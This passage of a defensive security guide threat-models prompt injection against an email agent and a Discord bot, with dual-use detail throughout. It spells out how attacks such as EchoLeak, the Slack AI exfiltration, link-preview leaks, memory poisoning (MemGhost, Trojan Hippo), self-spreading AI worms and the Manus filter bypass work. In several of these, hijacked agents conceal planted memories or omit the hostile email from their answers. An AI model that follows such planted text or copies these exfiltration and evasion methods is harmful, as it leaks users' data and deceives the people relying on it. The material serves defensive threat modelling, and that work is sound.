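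Everybody who can read a shared channel can see the answers a bot posts there, which can do harm even without an attacker. A moderator might ask the Server Bot in a public channel how the team dealt with a complaint, and the bot might quote the moderators' private discussion. If Kit asked the same question, Kit could read the discussion in the public answer and wouldn't need the bot to send it anywhere else.

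### Web addresses that carry data

An agent that cannot send messages to strangers can still leak data through web addresses. A web address can include extra text after the site's name, and the site's server normally logs the whole address when a program requests it. If an attacker gets the model to write a customer's phone number into an address on the attacker's site, any program that opens the address sends the number to that site. The program could be a browser after the user clicks a link, a mail program loading an image, or a chat platform preparing a preview.

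### Slack AI in August 2024

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. PromptArmor, a company that monitors the risks of AI products, found that an attacker could use it to steal text from private channels. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes these steps:

1. A developer saves an API key, a password that software uses, in a private channel with no other members.
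2. The attacker, who has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel and posts text there about how to answer questions concerning the key.
3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search returns the key and the attacker's post, because it covers public channels that the developer has never joined.
4. The model writes what looks like an error message, with a link for logging in again. The link's address contains the key.
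5. The developer clicks the link, and the attacker's server logs the key.

Slack AI searched with the developer's permissions, which made it the confused deputy. The attacker never had access to the private channel and didn't need to know what was in it. The answer cited only the developer's own channel, and the attacker's post did not appear on the first page of search results.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later, Slack called the evidence insufficient and said that all members can search public channels by design. The attacker's post was in a public channel, but the stolen key came from a private one. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific", noted that the attacker needed an account in the workspace, and reported no evidence of unauthorised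 access to customer data.

PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on its own test data and gave no success rate. It did not test the most serious version, in which someone without an account might plant text in a PDF that an employee later uploads. PromptArmor considered this highly likely to work, but had finished its tests before Slack AI began to read uploaded files on 14 August.

Needing an account is a real obstacle in a company's workspace. On the Server Bot's public server, it takes a minute to get one.

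### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early attack in which a phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the problem in July 2024.

EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in January 2025, worked without a click. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attacker needed some other way out. The attack went as follows:

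1. The attacker sends an employee an email worded as instructions to a human reader. It doesn't mention AI, and Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. The email is long, with sections that claim to be guides to different office topics. This makes a search more likely to find it, whatever the employee asks about.
3. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and the software adds part of the email to the context along with internal material.
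4. The model follows the attacker's text, picks out the most sensitive information in the context and writes it into the address of an image. Copilot's filter for outside links misses the address because the attacker has specified a less common notation.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Copilot's page allows images only from listed sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, will fetch any address that it receives.
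6. The Teams service requests the address, and the information appears in the attacker's log.

The attacker also told the supposed human reader never to refer to the email, and Copilot left it out of its answer.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers, and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

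EchoLeak was "zero-click" in that the employee didn't have to click anything or even open the email, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that retrieved it. Ravia doesn't report how often this happened, and he didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but the only recorded theft was the researchers' own test.

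The attack needed the last three steps because Copilot could neither reply to the attacker nor freely contact outside sites. The Inbox Agent replies to strangers, so an attacker who misled it could skip those steps.

### Link previews and messages to the user

When anyone posts a link, Slack and Discord fetch it to show a title and picture. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, described the danger when a misled bot posts the link. The platform requests the address as soon as the message appears, so any data the bot has put in the address leaves before anyone clicks.

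In 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw was exposed to this attack on Telegram with its default settings. When PromptArmor turned off link previews in OpenClaw's Telegram configuration, the test data no longer reached PromptArmor's server. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* names Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams among the other platforms at risk. PromptArmor's charts show that the problem was not limited to one product, but they don't measure how common it is, because PromptArmor invited the public to test combinations of agents and apps and report which agent was responsible.

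Link previews matter when a moderator uses the Server Bot in a private channel. Kit can't see the bot's answer there, but if it contains a link to Kit's site, Discord will request that link to build a preview, and the request will send Kit whatever the model wrote into the link. Previews add little to an attack in a public channel, where Kit can read the answer directly.

Opening a web page is a sink for the same reason, even though it looks like reading. In the ShadowLeak attack, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, hidden text in an email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The researchers reported success in all their repeated tests. Because the request came from the provider's servers, the victim's company might have had no record of it.

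An agent that can write only to its own user may still leak data. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes a Microsoft agent that could email its user without approval. PromptArmor, under the same title, describes an attack in which the agent sent its user a Teams message with images whose addresses contained download links for the user's files. Viewing the message sent the links to the attacker, who could use them without logging in. The hostile text came from a file of instructions that the user had uploaded, but text in a stranger's message could leak data the same way. Even if the Inbox Agent could only write drafts, opening one might still leak data if the employee's mail program loads outside images.

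A list of trusted sites doesn't reliably prevent this. EchoLeak bypassed one through Microsoft Teams. @IT's *なぜChatGPTは「URLベースのデータ漏えい攻撃対策」を導入したのか* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave another reason in January 2026: many legitimate sites redirect requests, so an address on a trusted site can lead to an attacker's site.

### Why a mailbox is worth more than its contents

Even if the lighting firm's mailbox contains nothing more sensitive than the dates of school plays, an attacker may be able to use it to take over the firm's website if the firm logs in to its web host with that address. The attacker enters the address in the host's "forgotten password" form, and the host emails a reset link. The attacker then emails the Inbox Agent to try to make it find the host's newest message and send them the contents. With the link, they can set a new password and take control of the site. Willison gives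 a similar example, in which the attacker also has the assistant delete the reset emails.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) demonstrates part of this on Microsoft 365 Copilot. After the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot searched the mailbox and put an email's subject line, which contained a security code, into an image address. Copilot's software neutralised such images only after the answer was complete, by which time the browser had already requested the image. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, though it scored 6.5, or medium, on the standard severity scale. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and Varonis doesn't describe an actual account takeover.

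Taking over an account this way is harder than stealing an old booking. The agent has to read the attacker's email before the reset link or login code expires, and a login code is usually useless without the password. If the web host also requires a code from the manager's phone, the reset link alone won't be enough. Since the Inbox Agent can't delete mail, the reset email stays where an employee may notice it. The assets row should still include every account that uses the mailbox for login or recovery.

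### False answers from a read-only agent

If the firm limits the Inbox Agent to searching and summarising mail, and displays its answers as plain text, a stranger can no longer use it to send anything but can still influence what it tells employees.

PromptArmor demonstrated this with a second attack on Slack AI. A user asked for messages from a particular colleague, and the answer contained a phishing link from the attacker's post. This time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random, so a user can't rely on them to show where a false statement came from.

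In Wu and colleagues' 480 trials, the goal attackers achieved most often was showing the user false text. The lighting firm's agent cannot move money, but it might report that the lamp supplier has a new bank account, and an employee might then pay an invoice into that account. The agent might also leave a cancellation out of its summary, so that a crew drives to an event that isn't happening. Omissions are especially hard to notice because people ask for summaries to avoid reading the emails. The owner should therefore list "an employee acts on the answer" as a sink.

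### How removing one permission deletes paths

Consider only the theft of other customers' bookings. The Inbox Agent has at least four sources of outsiders' text: email bodies, attachments, forwarded mail and the contact form. It has three ways out: a reply, an email to a new address, and a link or image that some program opens. If every source can lead to every way out, there are

4 × 3 = 12

paths. If the firm's code lets the agent reply only to the address that wrote to it, four of them disappear, along with the false invoices to customers. Removing links and images from everything the agent writes deletes another four. The remaining four all end in a reply to the attacker.

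Limiting the search removes all 12. While the agent deals with the school secretary, the software could let it search only her correspondence, and give it a separate tool that reports whether lights are free on a date without showing who has booked them. This works only if each enquiry has its own context, because an agent that handles the whole morning's mail in one context can already see the other customers' emails.

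Removing one source would eliminate three paths, but the owner may have overlooked other sources. Removing a way out also blocks any path from those sources that uses it.

Without permission to delete messages, the Server Bot can't delete any for Kit, whether Kit asks directly or plants a post. Without access to the moderators' channel, it can't reveal what moderators say there unless someone pastes the discussion into its context. It could still give members false answers after both changes.

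The owner should test that a removed permission no longer works. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Rovo, an assistant for workplace software, could leak data despite an organisation's controls on web search.

### The harm row for both systems

These entries describe the systems before the owner removes anything:

| Harm | Inbox Agent | Server Bot |
|---|---|---|
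| Discloses | Other customers' mail, reset links and login codes, through a reply, a new recipient, or a link or image | Private channels that its account can read, through a public answer or a link preview |
| Sends | False invoices or phishing messages from the firm's real address | Phishing links and other posts under the server's name |
| Deletes | Nothing, because it has no tool for this | Any post that its permissions cover, permanently unless the owner keeps copies |
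| Misleads | Employees, through false or incomplete summaries; customers, through false replies | Members and moderators, through false answers about rules or past posts |

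## Allow for stored memory and for spread between agents

Nearly all the attacks in the harm row finish in the session in which the agent reads the attacker's text. They can last much longer if the agent has persistent memory, which is notes that it stores and rereads in later sessions. Suppose the lighting firm turns this feature on so that the Inbox Agent can keep track of which school wants its deliveries before eight. Suppose the firm also sets the agent to check for new mail every hour. Each check is a background run, a scheduled run that starts without a user message.

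On Monday, an agent running in the background opens a stranger's email that gives a new address for orders to the lamp supplier. The agent saves this as a note about the supplier. When an employee asks for more lamps on Thursday, the agent finds the address in its notes and sends the order to the attacker.

### Write, read again, act

Zha and Wang describe attacks of this kind as a sequence of three events:

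W(f, t₁) → R(f, t₂) → A(t₃), with t₁ < t₂ < t₃

W is a write to a store f, such as a notes file, under the influence of an outsider's text. R is an "exposed" read, one that puts the contents of f into the model's context. A is a high-risk action, such as sending a message or changing the agent's settings. Weeks can pass between one event and the next.

Checking each session separately misses this sequence because every session looks normal. On Monday the agent read an email and saved a note, as the firm intended. On Thursday its context held an employee's request and the firm's own notes. The agent opened no mail that day, so a filter for hostile emails had nothing to check. To catch the attack, the software would have to record with the note that its content came from a stranger.

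Ordinary permissions can also block storage or spread without blocking the other. When Zha and Wang turned off messaging in one agent system, the hostile text still got into memory, and when they turned off file writing, the agent still passed the text on. Both stopped only when they turned off messaging and file writing together, but then the agent could not do its normal work.

Stored text can also gain authority. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, point out that software adds stored memories to the system prompt, which models trust more than tool results. Zha and Wang found that models complied even more often with stored text that the software loads into the user's turn, such as a list of scheduled tasks, though they give no figures for the difference. In both places, a stranger's claim is no longer marked as coming from a stranger.

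Even without a notes feature, the two running systems have a form of memory, because one searches old mail and the other searches old posts. An old email still includes its sender's address, but a note written in the agent's own words may not include the source of the information.

### MemGhost and WhisperBench

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a single email, rehearsed on a local copy and then sent blind, can complete the whole sequence. MemGhost, the model that writes the emails, is based on Qwen-4B, a small open model. Their test set, WhisperBench, contains 108 false memories that could harm someone's health, finances or security, among other things. They used 52 for training and kept 56 for the final tests.

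In each test, the agent worked through an inbox containing one hostile email among ordinary ones, either in a background run or in the foreground after a user asked it to check the mail. Then, in a new session, a user asked an ordinary question to which the false memory was relevant. The attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, its visible reply gave no sign of this, and the memory affected its later behaviour.

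| Agent and model | Run | Stored | Hidden from the user | Affected later behaviour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

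The Claude Code SDK is Anthropic's kit for building agents. The two agents ran on different software and different models, so the table doesn't show which difference made the Sonnet agent harder to attack. None of the five simple templates that told the agent to silently save the memory ever met all three conditions against either agent.

Zhang and colleagues wrote each of 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw's memory and kept only the 108 that produced the harmful behaviour. An untested false memory would probably succeed less often. But attackers can run the same test on their own copy of OpenClaw, so the selection is somewhat realistic.

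The tests start with the email already in the inbox, so they don't include a spam filter, sender authentication or a company mail gateway. Authentication would not stop an attacker who uses their own domain, but a spam filter might stop some of these emails, and the published rates don't account for this.

Two existing detectors missed many of the attacks. DataSentinel, which inspects each incoming email, missed 91.6%. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of what an agent did, missed 93.5% on OpenClaw and 40.4% on the Claude Code SDK.

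A much simpler measure worked better. The researchers added a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to say what it had checked and what it had done. The attack success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% on the Sonnet 4.6 agent. But the false memory still got into OpenClaw's store in 67.9% of these tests, so someone has to read the reply and delete the memory, and there may be nobody to do that during a background run.

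### Trojan Hippo

A planted note can also contain an instruction that the agent follows only when a certain condition is met. In the Trojan Hippo attack, first published in May 2026, an email gets the agent to store an instruction about a sensitive topic, such as tax or health. When the user brings up that topic in a later session, the agent emails the user's message to the attacker.

Das and colleagues tested this on a simulated email assistant. The attacker controls the sender name, subject and body of incoming emails, but cannot impersonate the user or alter other people's mail. This attacker knows more than the one in WhisperBench, including the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory. An automated search refined the emails for each type of memory, in up to 40 rounds of eight variants each.

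These are the success rates when the sensitive topic came up after 100 harmless sessions:

| Memory design | How it works | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved list | The agent saves facts when asked to remember them, and every session includes the whole list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | Another model extracts facts from each exchange, and the software retrieves the ten most relevant | 80% | 85% | 0% |
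| Retrieval | The software stores past conversations in pieces and retrieves the eight most relevant | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent history | Past conversation stays in the context until space runs out | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The researchers tested GPT-5 with emails refined against GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5's rates would probably rise if the search targeted it directly. The saved list held up well on the two OpenAI models but not on Gemini, so an owner can't assume that a design that was safe with one model will be safe with another.

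The exact percentages deserve some caution because success varied widely when Das and colleagues shuffled the order of the harmless sessions, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for retrieval. Success did not decline steadily over the 100 sessions, which suggests that waiting for a planted instruction to fade is a poor defence.

### Four ways to protect the store

Das and colleagues then tried four defences and searched again for an email that worked against each one. The last column is the average success on ordinary tasks, for the retrieval design only. All figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

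| Defence | Saved list | Mem0 | Retrieval | Recent history | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Store only what the user typed | Not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing from a session that read mail | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 71% |
| Cut each stored item to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | Not applicable | 89% |
| Label stored text and block sending | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

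The labelling policy marks a session as tainted once the agent reads the inbox. Anything the agent stores in that session gets the same label, and any later session that retrieves a labelled item becomes tainted too. A tainted session cannot send anything. A planted instruction can cause data theft only if it is in the context of a session that can still send. But the agent stored the instruction after reading mail, so the instruction is labelled and retrieving it blocks sending. The attack therefore fails whatever the model does, provided the software never loses a label.

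This guarantee would stop the Inbox Agent from doing its job. Every session that reads an enquiry is tainted, so the agent could not reply unless an employee stepped in. The 71% average does not show this because it combines tasks that still work with some that fail every time. The policy also does nothing about false answers to employees.

Storing only what users type suits the lighting firm better, but if an employee pastes a stranger's email into a request, the software will store the stranger's text as the employee's.

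### Morris II

Spread begins when a compromised agent sends out text that compromises another agent. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built an early example, Morris II, that targeted email assistants (*Here Comes The AI Worm*, 2024). They named it after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet in 1988.

Morris II depends on a prompt that makes the model repeat it. With G as the model, x as the prompt, and w and y as the text around it,

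G(w + x + y) → payload + x

The payload is whatever the attacker wants in the output besides the prompt itself, such as private details from the mailbox. In one version, the assistant keeps received emails in a searchable store. A hostile email has no effect until the assistant retrieves it while drafting a reply to somebody else. The reply then contains a copy of the prompt, and the recipient's assistant stores it in turn. In another version, the prompt is inside an image, and the model's output causes the software to forward the email immediately.

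Cohen and colleagues used an assistant they had written, virtual machines on their own laptops, and their own emails. A later evaluation used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, one configuration compromised about one new assistant for every five messages generated. The stolen details went to other users along the chain, with no general channel back to the attacker. The study showed that such a worm could work, but nobody had observed one spreading through public email.

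### Worms that use scheduled runs

Two papers from 2026 studied agent software that people install, rather than purpose-built assistants. *AgentWorm* (March 2026) showed persistent spread over several hops between OpenClaw agents. The agents mistook hostile instructions for legitimate updates about coordinating their work.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, which Zha and Wang published in May, describes spread in five steps:

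1. The attacker puts text in a channel or document that the agent will process.
2. The agent writes the text, or its own version of it, to a store.
3. A later run, often a scheduled one, loads the store into the model's context.
4. The agent posts a message containing the hostile text to a shared channel.
5. Another agent reads the message and repeats the process.

Agents often summarise what they read, which can remove the part of the text that makes it spread. Zha and Wang therefore used one language model to write candidate texts, another to summarise or paraphrase them, and a third to judge whether the result would still work. They report that this helped but give no figures.

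They tested three open-source agent systems connected to services such as Slack and Telegram, using only their own accounts and agents. In each system, a single message compromised three agents in a chain with no further human action. A fourth chain, also of three agents, crossed from one system to another.

Zha and Wang withheld the names and versions of the systems while the developers worked on fixes, so an owner can't tell whether a particular product is affected. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts or the time each chain took. Its claim that every reachable agent could be compromised within minutes is an inference from how often scheduled runs occur. The reported 100% compliance comes from only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small and old by late 2026. Three hops show that the cycle can repeat, but not how far it would spread among agents with different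 owners.

### The proposed defence

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, tries to break the sequence of write, read and action wherever this costs the user least. Its central rule is that exposed reads of a store may come before outsiders' text influences it, but not after:

R, R, R, …, W, W, W, …

A file that breaks this order can still go to a program that checks its format, but not to a model that can take high-risk actions. Three other measures cover what this rule leaves out. The agent can't change its core settings. New memories go into a separate store and leave it only if they fit a fixed format and come from an allowed source. After the agent reads anything from outside, the software refuses high-risk actions or asks for approval.

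Under these rules, the stranger's note about the lamp supplier would have become a trusted memory only if its source was allowed. Zha and Wang prove that no hostile text can complete the sequence, assuming that the software controls every relevant read and action and that labels persist between sessions. The assumption is demanding because an agent with direct file system access could read a note without passing through those controls.

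They report that RTW-A blocked all the demonstrated attacks without disrupting legitimate work. However, they evaluated it on only one of the three systems and give no count of legitimate tasks attempted or refused. Sending a message to an outside party counts as high-risk, so the Inbox Agent would need approval for every reply to a customer. Das and colleagues did measure lost tasks, and their tests suggest that an email agent would lose a considerable number.

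### A spread estimate

Whether a worm grows depends on how many new agents each compromised agent goes on to compromise. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, R (no relation to the R for "read"). A simple version is

R = m × r × s

where m is the number of messages a compromised agent sends before somebody cleans it up, r is the share that another agent reads, and s is the share of those readings that compromise a new agent. Suppose a compromised agent sends 50 messages, agents read 10% of them, and 20% of those readings succeed:

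50 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1

Each compromised agent produces one more, which is the threshold for growth. Small changes on either side of it matter a great deal:

| Messages sent | Read by an agent | Successful | R | Expected new cases in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 10% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 10% | 40% | 2 | 32 |

Below the threshold, one compromised agent leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself, which is two when R is 0.5. Above it, the worm keeps spreading until it runs short of new agents to reach.

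Cleaning up faster lowers m. If the Inbox Agent sends 40 replies a day and nobody finds the planted note for ten days, m is 400, and R reaches 1 even if agents read only 1.25% of those replies. This agrees with Kephart and White's older result that a computer virus infection persists only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure, which *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises.

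### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have measured m, r or s for agents in ordinary use. Laboratory values exist for s, and the 20% above matches the Morris II configuration. MemGhost's higher rates can't replace that figure, because its emails only had to plant a memory, while a worm's message must also get the agent to copy it into later messages.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is the most detailed simulation. Its agents all run on OpenClaw and interact only through the files that their simulated users exchange. In the main version, an outside service run by the attacker restores the hostile text each time an agent writes a file. In groups of 30 agents, each agent compromised early went on to compromise between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. Between 18% and 55% of clean agents' file reads, depending on the model, involved a file containing the hostile text, and 69% to 100% of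 those reads compromised the agent.

The researchers chose how often the simulated users exchange files, and that partly determines the share of files that contain hostile text. In *Agent Smith*, an earlier simulation that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes, a hostile image spread to almost all the agents, in groups of up to a million, but those agents chatted constantly in pairs. The lighting firm writes mostly to school secretaries, and nobody knows how many of them have an agent reading their mail.

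An average also hides how unevenly a worm spreads. In the large groups studied in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of the compromised agents compromised no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. An agent whose output many others read is therefore a bigger concern than the average suggests.

Stronger models were more expensive to attack. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find a text that spread reliably among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the expense. The paper also cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI, which found that injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged during adversarial training of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI observed no effect outside simulated tool calls.

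### Memory and spread in both systems

Suppose the Server Bot also stores the server's customs in memory and removes spam every night. Kit can post a claim that the moderators have agreed to treat a rival's links as spam. If the bot saves this as a custom, the nightly run may delete the rival's posts without any moderator asking for a clean-up.

Clearing the bot's memory would not be enough to fix this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that an agent with a clean memory can pick up the hostile text again from files still in circulation. The Server Bot could find Kit's post in the history, or one of its own answers repeating the false custom, so its owner would have to delete the post and any such answers as well as the note. The Inbox Agent's owner would likewise have to delete the stranger's email and any sent mail that repeats its contents.

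The Server Bot contributes nothing to spread if no other agent reads its posts. If another bot reads them and also posts on other servers, hostile text can spread to those servers.

| Row | Inbox Agent | Server Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Stores that outsiders can influence | Notes about customers and suppliers; received and sent mail | Notes about members and customs; the server's history, including the bot's own posts |
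| When the agent reads them again | In any later session, including hourly runs with nobody watching | When a member asks a question, and in the nightly run |
| Delayed harm | Orders go to a false address; the agent forwards what employees tell it about a chosen topic | The bot deletes a rival's posts under a false custom, or repeats false rules to members |
| Route to other agents | Replies to correspondents whose own agents read their mail | Posts that other bots read, especially bots that also work on other servers |
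| Unknown | How many correspondents use such agents; how long a false note would go unnoticed | Which other bots read its posts, and what they store |

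## Judge which attacks are realistic

By this stage the threat model contains more attacks than a small firm can deal with, from a worm that spreads between schools' email agents to a stranger who simply asks for someone else's booking. The owner can use the likelihood row to rank them and start with the attacks that somebody would bother to try and that have a fair chance of working.

### Criteria for realism

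How realistic an attack is depends largely on the access and knowledge it needs, the number of tries, the payoff, and the chance that somebody notices.

Suppose an attacker wants the Inbox Agent to tell an employee that the lamp supplier has a new bank account. The attacker needs the firm's email address and the supplier's name, which may be on the firm's website. One email might be enough, and the attacker loses nothing if it fails. If it works, the firm pays an invoice into the attacker's account and may not notice until the supplier asks for its money.

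Taking over the firm's website with a reset link is more dramatic but less realistic. The attacker needs more knowledge and better timing, and would gain little from controlling a website about stage lighting.

Attackers may want something other than money. Kit has a grudge against one rival, and the people who got the Remoteli.io bot to talk nonsense in 2022 did it for fun. An owner who considers only professional criminals will underrate most attacks on the Server Bot.

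### Grades of evidence

Evidence that an attack works comes in four grades. The strongest is that criminals have used the attack, followed by researchers showing it on a live product, then on real software in a laboratory, and finally only in simulation. The grade is separate from the success rate. An attack that worked 85% of the time in simulation may fail against a product with a check that the simulation left out.

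LLMail-Inject and Trojan Hippo were simulations. MemGhost ran on real software in a laboratory. Bansal's *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration* summarises two more laboratory attacks on real software, both against OpenClaw. In one, the security company Imperva hid instructions in shared contacts and location pins, which OpenClaw did not mark as untrusted before version 2026.4.23. In the other, Varonis used a single email to get an agent to forward mock passwords and customer data to an outside address. Although the software in these tests was real, the researchers chose the settings and supplied the data.

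EchoLeak belongs to the live-product grade, as does a case Willison describes in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. When a user asked the email product Superhuman to summarise recent mail, one hostile email led it to send material from dozens of others, including medical and legal ones, to an attacker's online form. Superhuman fixed the flaw. Vendors usually do, so a demonstration on a live product may apply only to a version that no longer exists.

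Some vendors also pay for such findings. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, Meta paid $90,000 to a researcher who got its agent, Muse, to do things its safeguards should have blocked. The researcher's web page imitated messages from the agent's browsing tool. Someone who can break a famous product may therefore earn more by reporting the flaw than by using it, but the lighting firm offers no such reward.

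### The Manus demonstration

TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs attacked Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail. They first sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus warned the user that it was malicious. The researchers concluded from the wording of the warning that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a safety mechanism interrupted it.

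They therefore looked for a disguise that this mechanism would not detect. After trying common encodings, they used an obscure way of writing JavaScript code with only a few different characters. Manus ran the text as code on its own server while trying to decode it, and warned the user only afterwards.

Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. The researchers used a harmless test statement to show that a stranger's email could run code, but they did not steal anything. TechRadar does not report how many attempts failed.

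The Inbox Agent can't run code, so this attack won't work on it. The late warning is still relevant, because a warning can't undo the leak once the agent has sent the bookings to a stranger.

### Criminals' hidden text for AI assistants

On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described phishing emails that contained hidden text for AI assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on reputation. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment and its password. If the recipient overlooked the email, an assistant that followed the hidden text would still present the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary.

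Another of Barracuda's real-world examples is an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to list a change of payment details as a priority. This is very similar to the example of the false bank account for the lamp supplier.

This is the most direct evidence that criminals write messages aimed at email assistants, but it is limited. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine's account includes no victim and no assistant that complied. Barracuda also has a commercial interest, since its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) promotes the company's email protection as adapting to prompt injection.

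### Hidden text for AI filters

More of the hidden text in phishing emails seems aimed at the AI filter that decides whether an email reaches the inbox. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two examples in May 2026. One attacker padded a fake storage-renewal notice with an Adidas newsletter in zero-size type. Another added a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Neither passage contained an instruction. The attackers apparently hoped that enough harmless text would make the filter let the email through.

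Sublime's filter caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work," although he had seen a few dozen different cases that week. His statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because his company may have no record of an email that fooled its filter completely.

Attackers commonly pad phishing emails with harmless text. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the count in its title to Barracuda. According to Cyber Daily, Barracuda believes padding has become more effective because generative AI can quickly write new blocks of text. But rewriting the whole email may work better. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (2026), a university poster, adding harmless words to the start of phishing emails cut a detector's success from 99.7% to 95.9%. Having a language model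 rewrite the emails in polished business English cut it to 88.0%.

Bertiger and Wescott call padding indirect prompt injection, though it is closer to old tricks for evading spam filters. A later case from the same company looks more like injection. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe phishing emails containing text that imitated a browser's record of open tabs, partly in the voice of an AI assistant. They think the attackers wanted to distract an AI scanner from the phishing link. Sublime flagged these emails too. The text contains no instructions, so its purpose is uncertain. It might be leftover output from an AI tool the attackers used to write the email, though Scholten and Filar don't discuss this possibility.

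Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* similarly reports indirect injection in actual use on the web. Its example, as Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes it, is a scam page with hidden text intended to make an AI system approve the page's advertisements.

### A million false alarms

Counts of hidden text can be badly misleading. Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but can spell out a message that software reads, and security researchers have often used them to demonstrate prompt injection. When Microsoft (2026) searched email for these characters to find such attacks, the search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

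Microsoft's researchers checked a sample of the messages that their search for invisible characters had flagged. Phishers had inserted a single invisible character into words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them, and none of the sampled messages contained instructions to an AI assistant. An early version of the search had also flagged the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters.

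Microsoft looked for only one hiding technique, so attackers may have used others. Still, the raw count would have overstated the number of prompt injections by a million.

### Criminal tools for indirect injection

In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals on closed forums were selling generators for hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The email generator hides the hostile text by making it white on a white background. The calendar tool puts the text in the meeting agenda. The test invitation appeared in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it.

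Proofpoint calls the methods experimental. In one PDF, the instruction was in a part of the file that an agent may never process. The researchers had not seen criminals use hidden text in email regularly or at scale. An advertisement for a tool doesn't show that the tool works.

Proofpoint's explanation, which it labels as speculation, is that attacks on people still pay well enough. Some invented figures show how this could be true. Suppose a criminal sends 100,000 phishing emails and 1% of the recipients fall for them. That makes 1,000 victims. If 5% of the mailboxes have an agent that can act on mail, and 2% of those agents follow a hidden instruction, the result is

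100,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 100

The email that Barracuda described was written for both people and agents, and adding a hidden paragraph for agents takes almost no extra work. The low return from attacking agents therefore won't keep hidden instructions out of ordinary phishing. It may explain why few criminals have built their business around agents, and a criminal who had to choose would write for people.

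### Public bots that hold money

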